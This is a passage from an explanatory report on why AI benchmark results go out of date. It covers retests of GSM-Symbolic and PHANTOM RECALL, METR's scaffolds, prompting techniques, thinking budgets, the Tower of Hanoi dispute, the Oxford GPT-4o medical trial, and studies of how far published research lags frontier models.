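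On these questions, scores again dropped by almost as much as in the original result. The researchers then had GPT-5.5 sort the added clauses into irrelevant, ambiguous and relevant, and kept only the 117 of 945 that it classed as irrelevant. These included a bulk discount for customers who buy 50 or more anchors, attached to a question about a smaller order. Among the clauses removed was a remark that some of a basketball player's three-point shots had later been ruled two-pointers, which could well change the total. On the 117 remaining questions, the models scored between 0 and 2 percentage points lower than without any extra clause, and none of these differences was statistically distinguishable from zero.

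The GPT-4o result is the most informative because a fixed snapshot can't improve. GPT-4o handled the clean questions too, so the difference has to come from the questions. If only Claude Opus 4.6 had handled them, the natural conclusion would have been that models had improved since 2024. With the cipher, the researchers kept the questions and changed the model, so the higher scores show a change in the model. A retest that changes both at once can't show which one caused the difference, and the simplest remedy is to run the old model on the new questions too. For any finding that seems to have expired, including those in Queen and Zou's retest of fifty, it is worth asking whether the original number was sound.

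The retest has several limits. Without Apple's questions, nobody can check how many of them were ambiguous. A model wrote the new clauses, which may be easier or harder than the originals. The retest also has only 117 clean questions, so the score of a model that gets about 95% right could be off by roughly 4 points either way by chance. That rules out a 32-point drop but not a 3-point drop.

The audit is the weakest part of this evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 also sorted the clauses, and kept 36% of them where GPT-5.5 kept 12%. Their agreement score was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The drop vanished with either auditor's selection, which is reassuring, but both auditors are language models and may share the weakness that the test was meant to find. If a clause misleads models, it may also mislead the auditor, which would then remove it as ambiguous. One rejected clause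 said that the same bags contained 8 kg each last season. A careful reader would ignore that weight, just as they would ignore last year's prices in the question about Liam.

Flaws in the test therefore caused part of the original drop and a real weakness caused the rest, but the retest doesn't show how much each contributed. To find out, Apple would have to release the original questions and people would have to label them. Until then, the 63.1% is a poor basis for claims about how well GPT-4o reasons, and a worse one for claims about later models.

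### New names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* made a milder claim as well, that accuracy falls when only the names and numbers in a question change. This has also weakened under scrutiny, and again on the original models. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of the 25 models again, all of them open and fairly small. They pointed out that 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent pieces of evidence, because a model that finds one version hard will probably find the others hard too. They therefore fitted a statistical model in which each template has its own difficulty:

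$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{correct}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{Variant} + \beta_2 \cdot \gamma + u_{\text{template}}$$

Variant is 1 for a rewritten question and 0 for an original, so β₁ measures the effect of rewriting. The term u is the template's difficulty, and γ measures the size of the numbers in the question by summing their base-10 logarithms.

Without γ, the effect of rewriting was statistically significant in 8 of the 20 models. The rewritten questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and once Długosz and colleagues allowed for this, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that their results are not significant under a different choice of test, though they don't think this matters much. Their view has some support, since most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions and a lack of significance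 doesn't prove a lack of effect. But GPT-4o's score barely changed, from 95.0% on the 100 original questions to 94.9% on the rewritten ones.

### Familiar puzzles with a twist

Newer models still make mistakes when questions are reworded. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 well-known puzzles and 149 variants, which changed details so that the usual answer no longer applied. The best models solved nearly all the original puzzles. On the variants, OpenAI's o3 got 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%.

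In one old riddle, a condemned man must choose between three seemingly deadly rooms, and the safe one holds lions that haven't eaten for three years and so must be dead. The variant changes three years to three days. One model still chose the lions, with the explanation that they would be dead or too weak to hurt him. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call this phantom recall, meaning that the model gives the remembered solution to a different puzzle from the one it was given. *Embers of Autoregression* would also predict this error, because the famous answer is by far the most likely text to follow a puzzle that looks so much like the original.

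Some of the variants have the same fault as the No-Op questions. In one, three ants on a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the question is how likely they are to collide. The official answer is zero, since they all walk the same way. Models treated the odd phrase as a mistake and solved the standard puzzle, in which each ant picks a direction at random, and one response stated this interpretation. In another variant, a dog crosses a river without a bridge and without getting its fur wet, and the official answer is that the dog is bald. Answering that the river was frozen is marked wrong, even though that explanation is plausible according to the marking guide.

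Faulty items like these make the 59.7% hard to interpret as a measure of what o3 can do. The comparison between models is more reliable, because every model was tested on the same items. o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved three that o3 missed. This is roughly what happened in the cipher task, where reasoning models did much better but were still not dependable.

All of those models date from May 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on 2026 models. *GIM* (2026), a broader set of reasoning tests, includes one puzzle of the same type. It adds weights, a load limit for the raft, and a dove that provides lift when held to the riddle of the wolf, the goat and the cabbage. The traditional puzzle takes seven crossings, but here the traveller can carry the cabbage along with either animal and finish in three. Four leading models of early 2026, including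 GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.796 out of 1 on it, with partial credit. One puzzle can't establish a trend, but the score suggests that the models mostly noticed the changes and could still lose marks on an altered version of a familiar puzzle.

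## Prompts, scaffolds and thinking time: test set-ups built for older models

The kiwi questions were flawed because of their wording. A test with sound questions can still mismeasure a new model if its prompts, software or time limits suit an older one. METR, a research nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, had this problem with o1-preview before OpenAI released it.

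### o1-preview in a scaffold for earlier models

METR tests how well models carry out long tasks without help. In August 2024 it gave GPT-4o a simple scaffold and 77 tasks in fields such as software engineering and cybersecurity. Some of these tasks take people several hours. METR received o1-preview on 3 September and stopped testing on 9 September.

OpenAI's *o1 system card* reports that o1-preview did worse than already public models in METR's basic scaffold, where it struggled to use the tools and respond to feedback. But METR found it better than public models at writing code in one go, making plans and suggesting corrections. To use these strengths, METR changed the scaffold so that o1-preview advised other models and the agent chose among several options at each step. The resulting agent performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model, did in the basic scaffold.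 The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models, which suggests that the basic scaffold had held back o1-preview in particular.

The adapted result partly reflects the abilities of the models that took the advice, so it doesn't measure o1-preview alone either. METR declined to treat it as an upper limit because few of the remaining failures seemed to reflect fundamental limitations.

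OpenAI's *o1 system card* (December 2024) describes the same thing happening with an early version of the full o1. In the basic scaffold, it seemed to do worse than a public model. In a scaffold that chose among six options at each step, it beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet's basic-scaffold result and matched people who had two hours per task. Testing only in the basic scaffold would have made OpenAI's new model look like a step backwards. METR still judged about 70% of the remaining failures to be probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. Fixing those might not have turned all of them into successes, since a model that gets past one obstacle can fail at the next.

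### How far the scaffold moves a score

SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real problems in open-source Python projects. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the scaffold changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese reasoning model. Epoch AI found that no other part of the set-up mattered as much. It significantly upgraded its own scaffold in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Comparing an older model's score from before the upgrade with a newer model's score from after it therefore measures the change in scaffold as well as the change in model.

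No single correction can fix this, because the same scaffold affects models differently. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models on several tests of agents. On GAIA, the test of general assistant work, switching from a general-purpose scaffold to a specialised one improved some models and hurt others. On most of the tests, changing the scaffold substantially changed the models' ranking. On ScienceAgentBench, the specialised scaffold made models cheaper and more accurate. In the most extreme cases across the tests, a specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

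*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that the choice of scaffold changed the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40, but changed a model's pass rate by no more than 8 percentage points.

METR has also tested whether its scaffolds disadvantage newer models. One of them, Triframe, dates from the o1-preview evaluation. Before each action, one copy of the model gives strategic advice, others propose actions and others rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the top-rated one. In ReAct, the simpler alternative, the model takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares these two with the model developers' own coding scaffolds. It compares them by time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes about half the time.

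METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results to see whether the differences could be due to chance. For Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so there was little sign that either scaffold was better. For GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so if anything Triframe, the older scaffold, was better. GPT-5 with Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help when there was no user, perhaps because Codex is mostly for interactive work.

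A specialised or newer scaffold therefore isn't necessarily better. The o1-preview problem was a mismatch between one model and one scaffold, and such mismatches can recur. In METR's preliminary results, GPT-5 does better in Triframe, while Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct.

### The ageing of prompting advice

Users of GPT-4-generation models had a large body of advice on how to write prompts. One technique, few-shot prompting, puts a few worked examples before the real question to show the model the format of a good answer and resolve ambiguities in the instructions. Another adds "think step by step" to get a chain of thought, which a reasoning model writes anyway.

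Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, tested such techniques on three pairs of older and newer models. The models had to write Python functions taken from real projects, and the researchers ran each project's tests on their code. After exclusions, each model attempted 195 functions three times with each prompt. A fourth kind of prompt, contrastive prompting, added correct worked reasoning and deliberately scrambled reasoning labelled as wrong. The table gives the average number of functions that passed.

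| | Plain request | Two examples | "Step by step" | Right and wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | 90.0 | 80.7 | 88.3 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 85.0 | 81.0 | 90.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | 68.0 | 69.7 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | 74.3 | 71.7 | 77.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.7 | 75.0 | 74.3 | 72.0 |
| Mistral Large | 79.3 | 88.7 | 76.3 | 89.0 |

The gain from adding examples to the prompt fell from about 10% for GPT-3.5 to 3% for GPT-4o. Rudyk and colleagues conclude that newer GPT models have already learned much of what these prompts used to supply, while Qwen models still benefit. However, only Qwen2.5 gained, and Qwen2 did worse with every technique in the table. The "step by step" prompt didn't help either GPT model. It helped Mistral 7B and hurt Mistral Large, but Mistral Large is also a far bigger model, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of a newer version.

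The evidence that examples help newer GPT models less is weaker than it looks. In the new study, examples raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 42.3% to 43.6%, a gain of 1.3 points, compared with 4.3 points for GPT-3.5. In an earlier study of the same tasks, they raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 47.7% to 51.6%, a gain of 3.9 points. GPT-4o's gain therefore differs between the two studies almost as much as it differs from GPT-3.5's gain in the new one. Rudyk and colleagues offer no clear explanation for GPT-4o's lower scores in the new study, and they report no significance tests.

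None of the six is a reasoning model. The set-up capped each reply at 1,024 tokens, which is plenty for a short function but could cut off a reasoning model before it began to answer. For reasoning models, Rudyk and colleagues rely on an earlier comparison in which o1-mini often did at least as well with a plain request as with a structured prompt.

Some test software also still includes the old advice. For GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Epoch AI found "Let's think step by step" in the template of one widely used testing package and a similar line in an older OpenAI package. The template OpenAI published with gpt-oss, its open reasoning model, has no such line. Epoch AI tried different prompts and sampling settings on gpt-oss and got average scores between 74% and 80%, with no statistically significant differences. The old instruction is therefore probably harmless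 on this kind of test.

Some prompting advice, such as telling a model that it is an expert, may never have worked. Penn Today describes a Wharton School study that tested six models on graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law. Giving a model an expert role brought no consistent gain in accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Without a matching result for older models, the study can't show that expert roles have stopped helping.

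### Accuracy depends on the thinking budget

A reasoning model's accuracy on a test depends on how much computation it is allowed to use. Accuracy usually rises with more computation and then flattens. On the 2024 AIME, for example, o1's accuracy rose from 74% to 83% with 64 times the computation.

METR draws these curves for agents by counting a run as a failure if it hasn't finished within a given number of tokens. Suppose an older model solves four of ten tasks, all within 1 million tokens, and a newer one solves seven within 16 million tokens but only one within 1 million. The older model then scores higher with a limit of 1 million tokens (40% to 10%) and lower with a limit of 16 million (40% to 70%). Both comparisons are correct, but a report that gives only one of them without stating the limit can't be used to judge progress between generations.

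The curve also shows whether a larger token budget is worth trying. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code hadn't clearly flattened at 8 million tokens, so METR reran the test with 32 million. The preliminary time horizon barely changed.

A test can also have limits that the evaluator didn't choose. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA-Diamond, but that some companies that host the model allow fewer. Others cut replies off below the limit they advertised. GPT-4-generation models wrote short answers, so they would rarely have run into either problem.

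Giving both kinds of model the same token budget helps separate the effect of training from the effect of using more tokens. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. The non-thinking models could use their tokens on repeated attempts, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. This scoring favours repeated guessing, since a real user would have to recognise the right attempt. On MATH-500, an older set of maths problems, the thinking models had almost no advantage. Their advantage was larger on the 2024 AIME and larger still on the 2025 AIME. Shojaee and colleagues couldn't tell whether the newer contests required more reasoning or were less contaminated, so they turned to puzzles.

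### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves without changing the rules.

Shojaee and colleagues gave the models this and three other puzzles at increasing sizes, with 25 samples per size and a budget of up to 64,000 tokens for the Claude and DeepSeek models. The models had to print every move, and a simulator checked the list. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, and beyond some size they all scored close to zero. Near that point they wrote shorter chains of thought, although most had plenty of tokens left. Supplying the solution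 method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted these results as signs of a fundamental limit on how such models reason.

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen objected that the test treated models as failing to reason when they had merely declined to write out long answers. In one replication, a model described the pattern and added, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote correct ones in under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials for firm statistics. Lawsen also found that the test had marked models wrong for failing to solve River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, namely those with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three.

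The size of the output problem can be calculated from Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move. The last column below illustrates a different problem by showing the chance that a hypothetical solver that gets each move right 99.9% of the time produces a perfect solution.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list them | Chance of no slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
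| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0 |

With a budget of 64,000 tokens, even a perfect solver can't write out all the moves for 13 disks. Apple's revised paper drops the sizes above 12, along with the impossible River Crossing puzzles. But the limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the list of moves needs about 2,550 tokens. The first version of Lawsen's comment seemed to explain it, because Lawsen assumed that models write out the whole list again at every step. Commenters pointed out that they don't, and Lawsen acknowledges in the corrected version that the collapse comes well before the limit.

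Apple's strongest evidence is the position of the first mistake. In the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, it typically came at around move 40 of 255. A model that stopped early to save space would leave its list unfinished rather than make an illegal move. The models also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) supports Apple. In its Tower of Hanoi tests, no answer reached the 30,000-token budget, so token limits weren't the main cause of failure.

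Apple's conclusion still goes further than its evidence. The programs show that models could produce the method, so at least part of their difficulty with the Tower of Hanoi was carrying out hundreds of moves without a mistake. That would also explain why supplying the method didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues answer that supplying it didn't help in a less familiar puzzle either, and that removing the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's output didn't prevent its collapse. But removing randomness makes a model give the same output every time, and that output can still contain mistakes.

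The models in the dispute were early reasoning models, and later ones do better. La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini on its own solved 73% of their Tower of Hanoi problems, which steadily increased in size. In Corrêa and colleagues' planning tests, GPT-5 produced a valid elevator plan of 1,729 steps, which is longer than the solution to a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. Apple's finding that chains of thought shrink may not carry over either. Bohnet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning kept growing with the length of the plan, but they measured this on puzzles it solved, whereas Apple saw the decline near the point of failure.

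Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, still report a collapse. They tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle, and accuracy often dropped by more than half beyond a certain size. They argue that a model that truly reasons should get worse gradually, so a sudden drop points to shallow pattern matching. The imaginary solver in the table is a counterexample, because it makes one slip per thousand moves at every size, yet its success rate falls from 77% with eight disks to 2% with twelve. Utsho and colleagues also define the collapse point as the size at which accuracy falls fastest, but any falling curve has such a point.

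A different scaffold can move that point a long way. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system built from language models that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes more than a million steps, without a mistake.

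## A medical trial of GPT-4o, and the age of published evidence

In the tests described so far, researchers gave the model its task directly, but a patient who asks a chatbot for advice has to decide which symptoms to mention and how to interpret the reply. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how well people do this with GPT-4o and two other models of its generation. This is the Oxford study that drew complaints in February 2026 about its outdated models. The models were old by then, but the trial's main finding concerns the conversation between person and model, and nobody has shown that newer models have fixed the problem there.

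### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone at home has to decide whether to seek care. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. All three agreed on the right course of action for each, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and their combined lists became the answer key.

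The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. One group had a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, another had one that ran on Llama 3, and a third had one that ran on Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and mostly relied on a web search or their own knowledge. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, and each group supplied 600 responses.

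When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

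The participants received £2.25 each to act out a written case, usually of a common condition, and weren't ill themselves. The scoring also favours long lists, because an answer needed only one relevant condition to count as correct. People listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so if the models listed more when they worked alone, the scoring would exaggerate their advantage. The scoring can't explain why the control group did better than the chatbot users, since it was the same for both.

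### Where the right answers got lost

The transcripts show how often the right answer came up in the conversation. The table gives the share of cases with at least one relevant condition.

| | Model alone | Mentioned in the conversation | Person's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

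With GPT-4o, 29 percentage points of the drop came from conversations in which the model never mentioned a condition that it could identify from the full scenario, and at least 31 more came from conversations in which it did. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, although the margins of error overlap, and there is no sign that this helped its users.

On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Of the conditions people put in their answers, 38.7% were right. People therefore chose hardly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

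Bean and colleagues also examined 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out important information, and in nine of those they never mentioned any further symptoms. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's answers could be.

The models made mistakes too. In two cases, a model focused on a phrase that had little to do with the problem, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model gave a British user part of an American phone number and Australia's emergency number. When two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words, the models correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

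### Were the models too old?

Axios reported that Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, pointed out that the study covered only these three models. The dates support his complaint. The trial ran from 21 August to 14 October 2024, and OpenAI released o1-preview during the trial. The researchers submitted the paper to Nature Medicine in May 2025, and the journal accepted it in October. It appeared online on 9 February 2026, four days before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

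GPT-4o was about three months old when the trial began, so the researchers chose a recent model. The model became outdated during the 16 months between the last participant and publication, more than nine of which came after submission.

Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound and say that newer models, including reasoning models, will probably do better on medical benchmarks. They don't know whether people who use those models will also do better.

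The figures in the table are the best reply to Roose. Given the full scenario, GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases, so a perfect diagnostician could have added only about five points. Most of the loss came from what people left out and what they did with the answer, and better reasoning about a complete case would fix neither. The reply is weaker for the course of action, which GPT-4o alone got right only 64.7% of the time. A model with better judgement could improve on that considerably.

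*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) gives a reason to expect the problem to persist. It accepts that the best reasoning models now match or exceed doctors on hard diagnostic tasks, and argues that they don't lack knowledge. But pre-training teaches a model to continue the text it is given, not to notice a symptom nobody has mentioned. This account leaves out the reinforcement learning that sets reasoning models apart, though including it might not change the conclusion. The mathematics problems DeepSeek used to train R1, for example, contain everything needed to solve them, so they give a model little practice in asking for missing facts.

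Later models could avoid this failure. Doctors interview patients because patients don't know which symptoms matter, and a developer could train a model to interview them too. The models also clearly made some of the errors in the transcripts themselves, such as the contradictory advice about the headache, and later models may make fewer of them.

### What tests of later models can settle

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the trial with human participants and a later model. Newer studies have been done without participants, but Bean and colleagues' comparisons show why these are a poor substitute.

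The researchers gave the three models 236 exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations. They were also unnaturally consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. The simulated patients and real people succeeded at naming a condition in different scenarios.

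Fraile Navarro and two colleagues tested later models in response to a different study, which examined OpenAI's health service, ChatGPT Health. According to Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, that study found ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. For example, it told patients with impending respiratory failure to see someone within 24 to 48 hours. OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, and that the company continuously updates the model.

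Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) examined the first part of that reply. The original study had made the model choose between options A to D and had prevented it from asking questions. The three researchers gave 17 scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both in this exam format and as messages a patient might write. Accuracy was 6.4 percentage points higher with the patient-style messages. Since the same models answered in both formats, the original set-up probably made chatbots look somewhat worse than they are. But no real patient had to decide what to type or whether to follow the advice, so the result does not change the Oxford finding.

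*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) comes closer to the problem. It argues that benchmarks skip the interview in which a doctor works out what the case is, because they use cases already put into medical form. It tests whether models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude ask the key questions before giving advice, and whether they correct a patient's unsafe plan. A model that passed would address one of the two losses in the table, but people could still ignore what it told them.

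Only a new trial with people can settle the matter, and it need not be expensive. The original trial's 1,298 participants received about £2,900 in total. Llama 3's weights are public, so researchers could include it again as an unchanged point of comparison. They would also need a new control group, because an ordinary web search now often returns an answer written by AI.

### How far published studies trail the frontier

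The Oxford trial is one case of a general delay, which Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, set out to measure. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026. They kept 18,574 that tested a named language model on an applied task, such as one in medicine, law or education. A language model extracted the details, and the two authors checked a sample by hand. They distinguish three ways in which a paper can fall short of the systems its readers have in mind:

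- **An older model.** Something better had come out by the time of the test.
- **A cheaper model.** The developer offered a stronger version of about the same age, as when a study uses GPT-4o mini although GPT-4o is available.
- **Unreported settings.** The paper omits whether the model could reason at length, use tools or work in a scaffold.

They measure the distance in ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, with GPT-5 set at 150:

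$$\text{gap} = \text{ECI}(\text{best model available on the test date}) - \text{ECI}(\text{best model in the paper})$$

The median gap was 10.45 points, and it grew by 4.07 points with each later year of publication. Epoch AI puts the original GPT-4 at 126 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at 162. The frontier therefore rose by about 11 points a year on average, so the median paper tested a model roughly a year behind the best one available. At the faster pace of progress since early 2024, the same gap represents about eight months.

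The median gap of 10.45 points depends heavily on an assumption about test dates. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text could be analysed state when the test took place. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that it took place 180 days before publication. The median gap is 14.84 points if they assume no delay and 3.83 if they assume a full year. Among the 746 papers that state a date and whose model has an ECI score, the median is 3.52.

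The lower figure involves less guesswork, but researchers who record their test dates may choose models more carefully. The typical gap probably lies between the two figures. It was above zero under every assumption tested, so the claim that studies usually test weaker models than they could is much better supported than any particular estimate of the gap.

The figure for cheaper models is less robust. The median difference was 12.63 points when a stronger version from the same family had come out within 90 days of the tested model. Of the 4,014 papers in this comparison, 2,588 had tested GPT-3.5 Turbo when GPT-4 was available. Those two snapshots are dated exactly 90 days apart, but OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4 is one day earlier. Using that date removes the pair from the comparison and lowers the median to 8.54 points. The comparison also includes only papers for which a stronger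 version existed, so the median difference could not have been zero.

Of 1,044 abstracts about models that can reason at length, 2.2% state whether reasoning was on, compared with 21.2% of the full texts. Readers need this information to interpret a score, because the setting can change the results. GPT-6 Astra, for example, had very different results at low and maximum reasoning effort.

Small handicaps can also compound. If nine choices of model and set-up each preserve 90% of a model's performance, and they act independently, the result is 0.9⁹, or about 39% of the original performance. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of Python repair tasks, where nine steps reduce a score from 80.8% to 9.9%. Only three of the steps rest on direct measurements, and each of those three also changes the model, so the example illustrates the arithmetic and isn't an estimate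 of how much performance is lost in typical papers.

### When a finding about GPT-4o becomes a finding about "AI"

An old result misleads people mainly when the model it came from isn't identified. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusion about "AI" or language models in general rather than the models studied. The odds of an abstract doing this are rising by 23% a year.

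The abstract of the Oxford trial's paper names the three models, and *Frontier Lag* mentions the trial as one that identified what it tested. But the summary by Bean and colleagues on their institute's website opens with "chatbots still make terrible doctors". In July 2026, *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* still referred to GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ as "frontier LLMs". A reader who saw the finding there would have no reason to suspect that it dated from the summer and autumn of 2024.

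The Oxford trial would score well on the audit's ECI gap, because GPT-4o was a leading model when the participants used it. But the gap only covers the time up to the test date, so it leaves out the 16 months that followed, which Roose was complaining about. A paper can therefore score well on this measure even if it is badly out of date by the time someone reads it.

### Why medical trials test old models

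Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured how long after a model's release studies naming it were published. They collected 11,628 PubMed records dated January 2023 to June 2026. For each record whose title or abstract named a model with an identifiable release date, they counted the quarters from the release of the newest model named to the study's publication. The average delay rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026.

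Part of this rise is automatic, because a model that gets no further updates grows one quarter older every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated that if the mix of models had stayed as it was in 2023, the lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter. It grew by 0.329, so researchers' moves to newer models offset about 56% of the ageing (1 − 0.329/0.753).

Randomised trials tested much older models than other kinds of study did. The median trial tested a model released seven quarters before publication, compared with one quarter for the median preprint. The Oxford trial also appeared seven quarters after GPT-4o's first release in May 2024.

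Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that randomised trials are out of date because of the models researchers choose to test, not because trials take longer. They found that 62% of trials had tested a model family that its developer no longer updated, most often GPT-3.5 or an unspecified "ChatGPT", compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials lagged no more than other studies.

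If that is right, trials could become more current without becoming less careful. But the evidence is weak, because only 22 randomised trials named a family still in development, and the study's method of dating models would hide most of the effect of a slow trial. When an abstract names a family, the study assumes the trial used the newest version available at publication. A trial that tested Claude in 2024 and was published in 2026 therefore counts as a test of the 2026 Claude.

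The label "discontinued" also depends on hindsight. A team that chose GPT-3.5 in early 2023 picked a model then used by millions of people, and its developer stopped updating it while the trial was under way or in review. The study counts this as a poor choice of model, although much of the delay is the time taken to run and publish the trial. Choice surely matters too, since new trials don't have to use old models, but these data can't show how much of the delay each explains.

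### Speed against rigour

Rigorous studies are scarce as well as slow. Randomised, controlled and prospective studies made up 2.5% of Bin Tareaf and colleagues' records. Half of the randomised trial reports that named a model omitted its version, so readers can't tell exactly what was tested. Doctors who wait for the strongest evidence may get rigorous results for a product that no longer exists, and might reject a useful tool because of them. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that another group's system can overtake a result within a week of publication.

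But a fast evaluation would have missed what the Oxford trial found. The exam questions and simulated patients required no human participants, and both would have wrongly suggested that GPT-4o was ready to advise the public.

Independent research also checks what companies say about their own products. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, told Axios that peer-reviewed studies are needed because the only checks on the development of these systems are inside the companies. OpenAI's response to the ChatGPT Health study illustrates her concern. A company can respond to any published criticism by saying that it has since updated the model. That may well be true, but it isn't evidence that the updated model is safer, and the company is usually the only one able to test the new version before the public uses it.

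Companies also use published criticism to improve their models, so a study can go out of date partly because they fixed the problems it reported. That makes such studies worth publishing, even though their numbers may no longer apply to newer models.

The age of a model also doesn't show that a finding about it is wrong, as Gringras and Salahshoor point out. They did not rerun any of the studies in their audit, but they checked whether papers with negative conclusions tended to use weaker models and found no reliable difference. The planning results reversed when researchers tested later models, but o1 still did better on likely sentences, as GPT-4 had. Nobody could have predicted from GPT-4's age alone which of these findings would hold for later models.

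Researchers can also make peer-reviewed work more timely by posting a preprint while a journal reviews the paper and by testing newer models before publication.

### Adding later models before publication

*Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (Patel, Wang and Fan, 2025), a study of the Stroop task, appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and in the journal PNAS Nexus about fifteen months later. In the Stroop task, a classic psychological test, people see the names of colours printed in mismatched ink, such as the word "red" in blue, and have to name the ink colour. They must suppress the automatic response of reading the word.

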